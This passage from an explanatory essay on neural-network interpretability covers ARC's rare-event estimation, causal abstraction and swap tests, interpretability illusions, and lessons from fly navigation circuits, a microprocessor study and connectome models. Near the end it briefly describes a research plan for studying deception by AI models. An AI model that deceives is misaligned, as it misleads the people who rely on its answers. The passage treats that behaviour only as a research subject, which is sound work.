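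The results for rare events matter more for ARC's purposes. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a network's output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 test runs. For events with a probability of around two in a million, which that many runs would almost certainly miss, their typical error was less than 30% of the probability. A high output from a random network isn't a disaster, but the experiment shows that researchers can estimate the probability of an event they would be very unlikely to see in testing.

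Random weights make this much easier, because the method relies on activations staying approximately normally distributed, and training breaks the independence that keeps them that way. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, and trained networks to the much harder inductive step. In a trained network, a few particular combinations of units may matter a great deal, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to collect this information during training, updating the explanation each time the weights change.

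That step was still missing in 2026. At the start of the year, ARC said that matching sampling on its trained network of 432 weights would be a major research breakthrough. ARC and the company AIcrowd also set up a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to find better methods for random networks. AIcrowd's announcement calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation in ARC's sense. ARC is also betting that finding the explanation won't be much harder than training the network was, and Christiano puts the chance of that at less than 50%. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks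 there is a good chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

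## Is a higher-level explanation found in the network or read into it?

Christiano's view that everything a network does has a good explanation depends on there being something in the network to find. A sceptic might suspect that researchers read the explanation into the network. A large network has so many activations that someone with a favourite algorithm could probably find a pattern that fits it. Correct outputs can't settle the matter, as the counting and comparing networks show, so researchers need a way to check whether the network goes through the steps in the explanation.

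### Swapping activations between inputs

The main formal answer is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and the proposed explanation as two sets of variables, where each variable has a rule that fixes its value from the others. A mapping translates states of the network into values of the explanation's variables. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if

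translation of (network after a change) = explanation after the matching change

for every change that the mapping covers. The explanation therefore has to be right about what would happen if someone interfered with the network, as well as about what normally happens.

The usual change is an interchange intervention, which replaces some of a network's activations for one input with its activations for another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. A researcher might guess that it adds the first two, stores the total in a certain place, and then adds the third. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 (the source input) and copies the activations at that place into a run on 1, 2 and 3 (the base input). If the guess is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3, or 12, instead of 6.

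Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the explanation give the same output. When the base and source are the same input, a swap changes nothing and the test only compares ordinary outputs. Swaps between different inputs are additional tests that the explanation can fail.

Swaps also improve on probes, which are small models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A probe can succeed by finding information that the network never uses. If a swap changes the output in the predicted way, the swapped activations can at least affect the output.

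Geiger, Lu and colleagues presented their method partly as an answer to Lillicrap and Kording. They tested two networks on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using difficult combinations of words like "every", "no" and "not". One network, based on BERT, was right 88% of the time, and using swaps they found that it partly followed the structure of a logical procedure for the task. The other was right 46% of the time and showed no such structure. This is a success for higher-level explanation, but a partial match on sentences built from templates explains only a small part of what BERT can do.

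### A wrong explanation with the right outputs

The counting network shows how swaps can reject an explanation that gets every output right. Its formula is

y = relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

Suppose a researcher says that the first middle neuron counts the active inputs. On this account, the network then uses that count to compute the excess over one, stores the excess in the second middle neuron, and subtracts twice the excess from the count. The account gives the correct output for all four inputs.

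With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping only the first neuron's activation changes it to 2. By the step-by-step account, a count of 2 means an excess of 1, so the output should be 2 − 2 = 0. The network outputs 2 instead, because its second neuron reads the inputs directly and stays at 0 while both are off. The account is right for only 10 of the 16 possible pairs of base and source.

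| Account | What the researcher swaps | Outputs that match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The excess comes from the count | first neuron | 10 of 16 |
| The excess comes from the count | second neuron | 16 of 16 |
| The count and the excess both come straight from the inputs | either neuron | 16 of 16 |
| Both neurons together hold the count | both neurons | 16 of 16 |

The mistake was to assign the count to the first neuron alone. "Count, then correct" is therefore still a good explanation if the count is assigned to the pair of neurons, whose values are (0, 0) for a count of zero, (1, 0) for one and (2, 1) for two.

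A defender of the step-by-step account could object that the failed swap leaves the two neurons at 2 and 0, a state no input ever produces. But if the second neuron took its value from the first, the swap would have raised it to 1 and that state wouldn't have occurred. The objection is harder to dismiss in a large network, where a swap may disturb the activations in ways unrelated to the explanation.

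The test of both neurons together is much easier to pass. Swapping them replaces the whole middle layer, so the network always gives the source's output. The comparing network would also get every output right, even though its middle layer is in the same state for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and so can't hold a count. Geiger and colleagues would reject the explanation because no mapping from states to counts exists, but a researcher who looked only at the accuracy score would miss this.

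### Variables spread across several neurons

In trained networks, the variables in an explanation often don't match separate groups of neurons. Suppose a network uses two quantities, a and b, but one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b. Changing either neuron alone changes both quantities. A researcher can separate the two quantities by changing coordinates, since half the sum of the two activations is a and half their difference is b. If a is 3 and b is 1, the neurons hold 4 and 2. To change a to 5 without changing b, the researcher sets the neurons to 6 and 4.

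Distributed alignment search looks for such coordinates automatically by adjusting a rotation of a layer's activations until the swaps give the results that the explanation requires. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the rotated activations as divided into a separate part for each variable in the explanation and a leftover part for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

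In one standard test case, a network sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two answers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand that follows this algorithm. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and 531,441 ways to choose a base input and two source inputs, and the algorithm matched the network every time. When they trained a network on the task instead, one could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm, but a learned rotation showed that it did.

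A perfect alignment score can be misleading. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the search, reports perfect alignments for equality and for entailment between words, as when "poodle" entails "dog". But the entailment representation could be split into parts that represented the individual words. If a layer holds both words, replacing them with a pair from another input also replaces the relation between them, so the layer passes the test even if the network hasn't yet computed that relation. The equality representation couldn't be split this way, so it is much better evidence that the network had computed the relation.

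### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations would pass the field's usual tests if researchers could try nearly all of them. They trained a network to compute XOR, using two middle layers of three neurons each, and looked for explanations made of logic gates such as AND and OR.

They first searched for circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also searched in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry them out. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly under swaps, and between them they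 fitted in 159 places.

As the networks' middle layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had just one circuit with just one interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

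Even the counting network has more than one explanation if we check only whether its output is above one half. The first neuron could mean "at least one input is on" and the second "both are on", with the output above one half when the first is true and the second false. Every swap fits both this logical account and the one in terms of a count and an excess. The exact output separates them. Moving the first neuron's activation from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives an output of 2, as the count predicts, whereas the logical account predicts 1. Some of the disagreement between explanations may similarly come from tests that are too coarse.

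The huge numbers may exaggerate the problem for other reasons too. A circuit that can compute XOR in isolation may not be the one the full network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to show that the parts they leave out make no difference, which could eliminate many of the 85 circuits. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from the random noise they added, so it offers few ways to tell explanations apart. When they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But these points don't rule out the 159 placements, which passed the swaps in the full network.

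Choosing the simplest explanation is of limited help. Méloux and colleagues ask why we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. They also consider accepting several explanations. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. An engineer who only needs to predict or control a network may likewise accept two explanations of it, but should be more cautious if they predict different results from retraining the network, since at most one can be right about that.

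### Explanations that work for the wrong reason

An explanation can also pass a swap test because the swap activates a route through the network that plays no part in its normal behaviour. Suppose neuron p is at 2 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network depends on p. Neuron q can affect the output, but it stays at 0 for every input. The network passes the feature along through other neurons. Swapping either p or q alone has no effect on the output. But suppose a researcher takes an input without the feature and swaps in, from an input with the feature, only the part of the activations that lies along the diagonal between p and q. This changes the pair from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Neuron q is now on, so the output can change just as it would if the feature were present.

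Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that swaps along learned directions can produce this illusion by activating what they call a dormant parallel pathway. According to Méloux and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the network. That is a good reply for someone who wants to change the output, but it doesn't support the claim that the network keeps the feature along the diagonal, which is false in the example. Makelov and colleagues conclude that researchers need more evidence before calling a direction faithful, not that they should give up on such swaps. Testing p and q separately would provide some of that evidence.

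Simplified copies of a network can create a similar illusion. Researchers often study a model by reducing its activations to a few dimensions or sorting them into clusters, and assume that what explains the simplified version also explains the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on transformers trained to balance brackets and complete code. The simplified versions closely matched the originals on data like the training data, but less closely on inputs that required the models to generalize.

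The simplified version sometimes failed on the new inputs when the original model handled them, and sometimes did better than the original. When it did better, a researcher who trusted it would have credited the original model with a neater procedure than it had. Researchers who hope to find a tidy algorithm are especially at risk of this mistake, because simplifying a model can produce something that resembles the algorithm more than the original model did.

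### When every algorithm fits every network

Distributed alignment search usually allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any reversible mapping within each layer, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof requires that the possible inputs be countable, as pieces of text are, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every output be reachable from every layer. The network also needs enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

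Roughly, if each input produces a distinct state in every layer, the mapping can be a code book. For each state, it lists the value the algorithm's variable would have for the input that produced that state. For each swap, it supplies a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. This resembles naming one of Dennett's pictures "F", because all the information is in the code book.

The theorem doesn't apply to the counting network because (0, 1) and (1, 0) leave its middle layer in the same state, so no code book can recover which input was on. But in a trained version with slightly uneven weights, the two states would differ a little. An unrestricted mapping could treat this difference as a meaningful variable, even though the network barely uses it.

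Sutter and colleagues found that such mappings can also be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Ana and Ben met at the bar. Ben gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Ana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person. They used a reversible neural network as the mapping instead of a rotation. With this mapping, the algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The two smallest models never learned the task, and the algorithm fitted them better before training than after. The mapping had presumably learned to perform the computation that the explanation attributed to the model.

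### The rock that computes XOR

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this theorem with an old philosophical worry. On a simple view, a physical system carries out a computation if we can match its successive states to the computation's states. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this view makes the idea of physical computation trivial. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through many states. Someone could label four of them 0, 1, 1 and 0, and say that the rock had computed the outputs of XOR.

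David Chalmers answered that the parts of the computation must correspond to parts of the system, and that the causal relations between the parts must also match, even for inputs that never occurred. The rock fails this test because its parts would not have changed in the right way if the input had been different. Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger form of the triviality argument because it shows that, with unrestricted mappings, even the right responses to interventions are too easy to obtain.

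Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that such a mapping can fit to it. An engineer can use the mapping to find which changes will produce the result that the algorithm predicts, so it provides control, at least in principle. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. They find it hard to see what more anyone could demand for a single fixed behaviour of one network, but researchers almost always want to know more, such as what the network will do with new inputs or after further training.

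### Ruling out bad mappings

One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. This makes sense because a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so a single step is enough for it to extract any quantity that lies along a direction. If researchers need an eight-layer network to decode a variable, there is much less reason to think the model itself decodes it.

Networks may not always store information so simply. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that remember a sequence by encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size, and no rotation can separate the two. They knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but researchers who allow only simple mappings would miss one if it existed. If researchers allow complicated mappings, they may attribute to the network an algorithm it doesn't have. Sutter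 and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

Some cases are borderline. A circuit for comparing two pairs of objects could store whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, without storing whether the second does. The two stored facts imply the missing one. But to change the result for the first pair while keeping the second the same, an engineer would also have to rewrite the rule that produces the final answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that this circuit counts as comparing both pairs if the allowed mappings are broad enough, although many people would deny that it really does.

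We could also treat the mapping as part of the explanation and count its length, so that an explanation needing an enormous mapping would be a poor one. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers studying probes had a similar debate about complexity and accuracy, and never settled it. Their results suggest that complexity is still worth measuring. In the largest Pythia model they tested, an eight-layer mapping fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Mappings with one or two layers worked only later, and rotations came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained. The algorithm became easier to find as the model learned the task, which is what we should expect if the model was learning something like it.

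A preference for simple explanations also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects match, except for one combination that it wrongly treats as a match. A researcher could say that the network has the right algorithm but misrepresents that combination, or could add the exception to the algorithm and say that the network follows this longer version perfectly. The longer account fits the network better, but under it the network never makes a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the simpler account may still be better, for instance because it predicts more, or because the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it.

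The most convincing remedy is to test the mapping on cases that weren't used to create it. In the main experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the same names could appear in the sentences used to train the mapping and those used to test it. When they used different names for the test, even complicated mappings failed on the model with random weights. On the trained model, the complicated mapping still scored perfectly, and the rotation did reasonably well. Testing on unfamiliar names thus distinguished an algorithm read into a random network from one that the trained network may actually use.

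This doesn't solve everything, since a mapping could work for new names but fail for new kinds of sentence. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the point with a child who can say whether two pairs of shapes and faces are either both matched or both mismatched. If the child uses the proposed algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, the original explanation covered less than we thought.

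### Do networks contain explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which is that trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They argue that a network that generalizes to new data must be using regularities in the data, and that regularities make a short description possible. They conclude that training must have given the network some internal structure. They call the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure the "ur-explanation", and argue that it is unique.

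They then define an explanation as faithful if its intermediate states closely match the network's activations at each layer. Giving the same outputs is not enough. This definition resembles causal abstraction, and it would let researchers say that some explanations are wrong even when they sound plausible and predict the outputs.

The argument from generalization is a good reason to expect some structure, and the experiment with unfamiliar names supports it, but the argument doesn't show what form the structure takes. ARC's network of 432 weights generalizes well, but ARC's researchers could not say what most of its neurons were doing. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a family of theorems on which successful behaviour implies an internal structure, and note that none of them limits the mapping needed to find it. So we can know that a network uses a regularity without knowing where in the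 network it is represented, or whether the steps that use it resemble ours. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that some networks rely on memorized answers or a collection of faulty rules. They treat the claim that people can understand what networks have learned as a further conjecture.

Their definition of faithfulness also needs more detail before anyone can apply it. Comparing an explanation such as "the subject is plural" with a network's activations, which are numbers, requires a mapping between the two. If any mapping is allowed, nearly any explanation would match, so researchers have to decide which mappings to allow and how close a match must be.

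Uniqueness is the hardest part to defend. A complete record of a network's calculations may be unique, but people want a shorter explanation, which has to leave things out. What it should leave out depends on what they want to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this themselves. They hold that people can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and that even the measure of precision is a choice. They also point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and lie along directions. If so, different researchers could extract different explanations of the same network, and it is unclear what would make one closer than the rest to a single ur-explanation.

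Defenders of the hypothesis could give up uniqueness and still keep most of what matters in it. People choose the question, the precision and the allowed mappings, but not the result of the test. For example, anyone who claims that the counting network's first neuron holds the count, and that the excess comes from it, will wrongly predict the results of 6 of the 16 swaps.

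## What brain science shows about explaining large networks

Swapping activations to test an explanation is easy in an artificial network, whereas neuroscientists usually have to interfere with living cells. But they have been trying to explain large networks for much longer, and at least one of their higher-level explanations has passed such tests very well. However, one neuroscience study suggests that many of the field's usual methods would fail on a simple computer chip.

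### A compass described before anyone found it

Rats have brain cells that work together like a compass. Each cell fires rapidly only when the rat's head points in a particular direction, such as north, wherever the rat is standing. The cells keep firing this way for a while in the dark, though their preferred directions gradually drift. When one cell's preferred direction shifts, the others shift by the same amount. In 1995, *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, by Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, proposed a network that would behave this way.

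The cells are easiest to picture in a circle, ordered by preferred direction. Each cell excites its neighbours and inhibits cells further away, so the only stable pattern is a single group of neighbouring active cells. Neuroscientists call this group a bump, and they call the network a ring attractor because its activity settles into a bump somewhere on the ring. The bump's position represents the animal's heading.

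A toy version needs only eight cells. Each active cell adds 1 to its own total and to the totals of its two neighbours. It has no effect on cells two places away, and it subtracts 1 from cells three or four places away. A cell is on at the next step if its total is above 1. If cells 3, 4 and 5 are on, the totals are:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
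| Total | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −3 |

The same three cells stay on without any outside input, so the network stores the heading. Skaggs and colleagues added "rotation" cells to update the heading when the animal turns. A rotation cell becomes active only when it gets two signals at once, one from the compass cell at its own position and one from the inner ear indicating a turn. It then excites the neighboring compass cell, on the right for right turns and on the left for left turns.

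Suppose a right turn in the toy network adds 1.5 to the cell that follows each active one. Cell 6 reaches 1.5 and switches on. At the next step it inhibits cell 3, whose total falls to 1, so cell 3 switches off. The bump now covers cells 4, 5 and 6, and it keeps moving as long as the turn lasts.

The fruit fly's brain contains an actual ring, whereas Skaggs and colleagues used the circle only as an aid to explanation and did not claim that the rat's cells lie in one. In 2015 Seelig and Jayaraman, in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, recorded from neurons whose branches fill a doughnut-shaped part of the fly's brain, with each neuron covering one wedge. With its head held still, each fly walked on a floating ball that controlled a virtual scene. A single bump of activity moved around the doughnut as the fly turned.

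The bump stayed about the same width when the scene was more complicated. If these neurons had simply been mapping what the fly could see, their activity should have formed a wider and more complicated pattern. The bump also followed the fly's turns in complete darkness, with errors that built up over time. When the fly stood still in the dark, the network sometimes held the heading for more than 30 seconds.

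The bump could still have been displaying the result of a computation elsewhere in the brain. To test this, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used a laser to switch on a second bump elsewhere on the ring in flies whose compass neurons responded to the light. The original bump faded, and the artificial one remained after the laser went off. In the toy network, forcing cells 7, 8 and 1 on likewise reduces the totals of cells 3, 4 and 5 to 0, and the new bump then sustains itself.

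The artificial bump also drifted gradually around the ring. If the cells merely competed to be the most active, the bump should sometimes have vanished and reappeared far away. Kim and colleagues concluded that the compass neurons are part of the mechanism and don't just reflect it.

Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found neurons that match the rotation cells. Their activity depends on both the fly's heading and the direction of its turn. They send their output to a part of the ring slightly to one side of the compass neurons that drive them, as the theory requires. They fire about an eighth of a second after the peak of a turn, so they respond to turns rather than cause them. Blocking their output changed the activity of the compass neurons.

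The ring attractor theory is one of the best examples of higher-level explanation. It was developed to explain rats, but its mechanism required only general features, such as a certain pattern of connections between cells. About twenty years later, researchers found the predicted connections in flies. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman calls the fly's ring the clearest example of a ring attractor made of neurons. The evidence in rats is weaker. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, nobody has yet been able to measure the pattern of connections between head-direction cells in mammals.

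Heading is also unusually easy to explain, because it is a single angle and an experimenter can measure the correct value from the direction the fly faces. Lillicrap and Kording's doubts concern knowledge with a heavy tail of rare details, such as what people know about balloons, so a good theory of the fly's compass does little to answer them.

### The same behaviour from different parts

A locust's compass circuit has a similar layout to the fly's but different connections. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled both and found that either can work as a ring attractor. The fly's circuit responds faster to turns, while the locust's tolerates noise better. Describing both circuits as ring attractors therefore explains how the insects could keep track of their heading, but we need the connections to explain why the fly's compass would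 respond faster.

A circuit can also vary greatly while its wiring plan stays the same. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder studied a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They simulated about 20 million versions of it, varying the cells' properties and the strengths of their connections. Versions with very different settings produced almost the same rhythm.

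This is good evidence for multiple realizability, though the versions had much more in common than Fodor's shell beads and cheques. It also means a researcher can't work out a circuit's settings from its rhythm. Measuring one connection in one crab and another in a second crab might not help either, because the combined settings may not produce the rhythm, much as averaging two working XOR networks produced one that failed.

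### A computer chip studied like a brain

Neuroscientists can rarely check an explanation against the truth, because nobody fully knows how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) instead studied a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers such as the Apple I. They ran an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors as it started up three video games. They then analysed the state of every transistor at every moment as if the data had come from a brain.

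In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording began with lesions, the equivalent of damaging a small part of the brain to see what stops working. They forced one of the chip's transistors at a time to stay on and checked whether each video game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
| --- | --- |
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game stopped | 186 |
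| Two games stopped | 200 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |

No transistor is specific to one game, though a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor helps with a simple operation, such as adding two digits, and whether a game needs that operation early on depends on the game's code. For example, damage to the part that carries a 1 would do no harm to a game whose opening sums never involve carrying.

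The other methods also found real patterns, but the patterns suggested wrong or unhelpful conclusions.

| Method | What it found | Why this misled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort transistors by their connections | several "types" | the chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | a few transistors closely tied to brightness | the examples did not directly control brightness |
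| Look for correlations between pairs | very weak ones, as if transistors were independent | large groups were clearly coordinated |
| Average the activity in each region | rhythms like those in brains | the rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | several influences, some of them real | it missed a real influence in one game and suggested a false one in another |
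| Reduce all the activity to six components | components that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | this was correct but said little about how the chip computes |

Interpretability researchers use methods similar to several of these. They switch off neurons, label them by what activates them, and break activity down into components. The result is therefore a serious warning for them, particularly since Jonas and Kording had complete data and could intervene anywhere, so collecting more data could not have solved their problem.

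Unlike microprocessors, brains evolved, do many things in parallel, and can often cope with losing a cell. Jonas and Kording accept these differences and advise caution about generalizing from chips. But they also point out that the chip should have been easier to understand, since it has few parts, behaves the same way every time, and contains no mixture of cell types.

Another reply is that they used the methods without a hypothesis, which a good neuroscientist wouldn't do. They largely agree. They call their use of the methods naive and say they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contained them. They also think lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one operation instead of starting a whole game. *A dynamical perspective*, a paper about gene activity in single cells, applies the criticism to its own field, where researchers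 have also collected a great deal of data without a satisfying account of the mechanism.

The fly researchers started with a theory that made specific predictions, studied a simple behaviour, and wrote a new heading into the network instead of only breaking parts of it. The chip study did none of these things, which suggests that it is mainly evidence against searching for patterns without a theory.

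In Jonas and Kording's "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", the standard for understanding the chip is the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses registers and adders to carry it out. That account mostly ignores individual transistors, so the paper is not evidence against higher-level explanation. Such an account is harder to give for a trained network because nobody designed its parts the way engineers designed the chip's registers and adders.

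### What a complete wiring diagram adds

Biologists have had a connectome, a wiring diagram of a whole nervous system, for the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, but as He and colleagues note, the connectome was not enough on its own to explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. A connectome leaves out how each cell responds to its inputs and how chemicals released in the brain change those responses.

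Biologists now have a connectome for the adult fruit fly's brain and are finding ways to fill in what it leaves out. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network of 45,669 model neurons, wired like the parts of the fly's brain that detect motion. Neurons of the same type shared the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers. Lappalainen and colleagues set these by training the network to detect motion in videos, without recordings from flies.

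They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. Together, these versions correctly predicted whether a cell type responds more to light getting brighter or darker for all 32 types where biologists knew the answer. They also identified the fly's two known families of motion detectors. Versions with the right wiring but random cell properties still predicted the response to brighter or darker light quite well, but they did poorly on the direction of motion. Trained versions given only which cell types connect to each other also did poorly. Using both the connectome and the task gave much better predictions than using either alone.

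In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues modelled the whole fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, without any training. They built the model from the connectome, predictions of whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, standard values from earlier research, and one adjustable number for the strength of a single synapse. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired. After they shuffled the connection strengths, that motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

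They then used the model to predict which of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its mouthparts, and tested each type in real flies. The model identified 10 of the 14 types that did, with one false positive. That result is more impressive than its overall accuracy of 95% (101 of 106), because always guessing "no" would have been right for 92 types.

The model also missed some cell types. One of them inhibits a neuron that normally inhibits others. Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so this cell had no activity to suppress. Another seems to depend on a chemical signal that the model leaves out. A connectome can therefore support good predictions about some behaviours without including everything that causes behaviour.

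Some researchers guess what cells are for directly from their wiring. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) predicts that six types of cell help the fly see shapes, because their connections should make them respond to the orientation of nearby edges. This method is closer to what circuit researchers do with a network's weights, and experiments on flies can test the prediction.

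The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists face a trade-off between making accurate predictions and understanding their models. A simple formula from 1986 for estimating arm movements from brain activity is easy to grasp but rests on false assumptions, while a later neural network is more accurate but harder to understand. In reply, Crook and Kästner defended learning about the brain from models that are hard to understand. For example, the model that Lappalainen and colleagues built suggests that a cell type called TmY3 may belong to a second, separate pathway for detecting motion. Biologists can test this without first understanding all 734 numbers in the model.

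That reply is less helpful for artificial networks. A second network that accurately predicts the first may produce useful hypotheses about it, but it can also leave us with two networks that nobody understands. A trained network's file already contains everything that connectome researchers hope to reconstruct, but like the chip's wiring diagram, it doesn't explain how the network works.

### Which is easier to explain, a brain or an artificial network?

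Artificial networks are far easier to experiment on than brains. Kim and colleagues needed genetically modified flies, a laser and a microscope to change the activity in one part of one small circuit. A researcher with a language model can change any activation, undo the change, and run exactly the same input again. The fly's compass is less repeatable, since the bump's position for a given scene sometimes changed between trials. Laboratories can also study identical copies of an artificial network, which they can't do with a fly's brain.

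These advantages matter most to researchers who already have a hypothesis. If someone proposes that a language model uses a certain direction to store whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, they can test this with thousands of swaps in an afternoon and will usually find out quickly if they're wrong. Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their chip, but it didn't give them a hypothesis to test.

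Higher-level explanations are easier to find for brains than for artificial neural networks. The same brain regions do similar jobs in nearly all members of a species, largely because genes control most of the long-distance wiring. Turner-Evans and colleagues could use genetic markers to find the same type of neuron in every fly, and the shape of those neurons suggested what they might be doing. In an artificial network, a feature can end up in a different place when training starts from new random weights, and the neurons have no physical shape to suggest their function.

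The fly's brain may also divide into parts that affect each other very little. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* used a simplified model based on the wiring and found that small groups of neurons behaved almost independently. Earlier analyses suggested the opposite because they found short paths between almost any two neurons. Only experiments that stimulate real neurons can show how far a signal spreads. Jonas and Kording warn that brain regions can look more uniform than they are, because close studies of a region often find neurons that respond in many different ways.

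Artificial networks seem better for testing explanations, but brains seem to offer more clues about which ones to test. Developers can partly make up for this by training networks to have fewer connections or more separate parts. Even if a language model were as neatly organized as the few small circuits flies use to find their way around, it would be harder to explain as a whole because it has to handle almost anything people write about.

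### Working at several levels together

He et al., a group of brain and AI researchers, propose that interpretability researchers study a network at all three of Marr's levels and say which level each claim belongs to. They think the field has concentrated on which parts of a network do what and neglected what problem the network is solving. In their view, findings at one level should narrow the search at the others. For example, researchers can use the problem to decide which algorithms to look for, and rule out any that the network's parts could not run.

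The fly's compass is a good example, although He and colleagues don't present it as one. An animal faces only one way at a time, so its compass needs a single value that lasts in the dark and changes as the animal turns. Theorists arrived at the moving bump by working from these requirements, and their idea led biologists to look for connections shifted to one side. The model of the fly's visual system also combined levels, since it took its parts from the wiring and used motion detection as the problem to solve.

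He and colleagues apply their proposal to deception by AI systems. At the top level, researchers would ask what counts as lying for a model, what purpose it serves, and which situations lead to it. At the middle level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines these to produce an answer. At the lowest level, they would look for the parts of the network that do this and find out whether they are in one place or spread throughout it.

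This list of questions is a sensible plan, but it has not yet produced a result. The top level is also much harder here than it was for the compass. Seelig and Jayaraman could compare the bump with the direction the fly was facing. Researchers who think they have found an intention to deceive have no such measurement, and a model that says something false may be mistaken.

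## Do higher-level explanations predict what a language model will do?

Researchers can test a claim about a model's intention to deceive by checking the predictions it leads to, even though nobody can measure that intention directly. They can test claims about neurons, circuits and character in the same way.

An explanation deserves much credit for such predictions only if it does better than two simpler methods. One, proposed by testingthewaters, is to read the prompt and guess. The other is to sample the model by running it on similar prompts and assuming it will keep behaving the same way. Suppose people who read only the prompts are right 90% of the time about whether a model will refuse. An explanation that is right 92% of the time reduces those errors by only a fifth. Explanations are more useful when a behaviour depends on a rare trigger, when someone changes the model's internals,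 or when developers want to know what more training will do.

### Neurons that detect and steer

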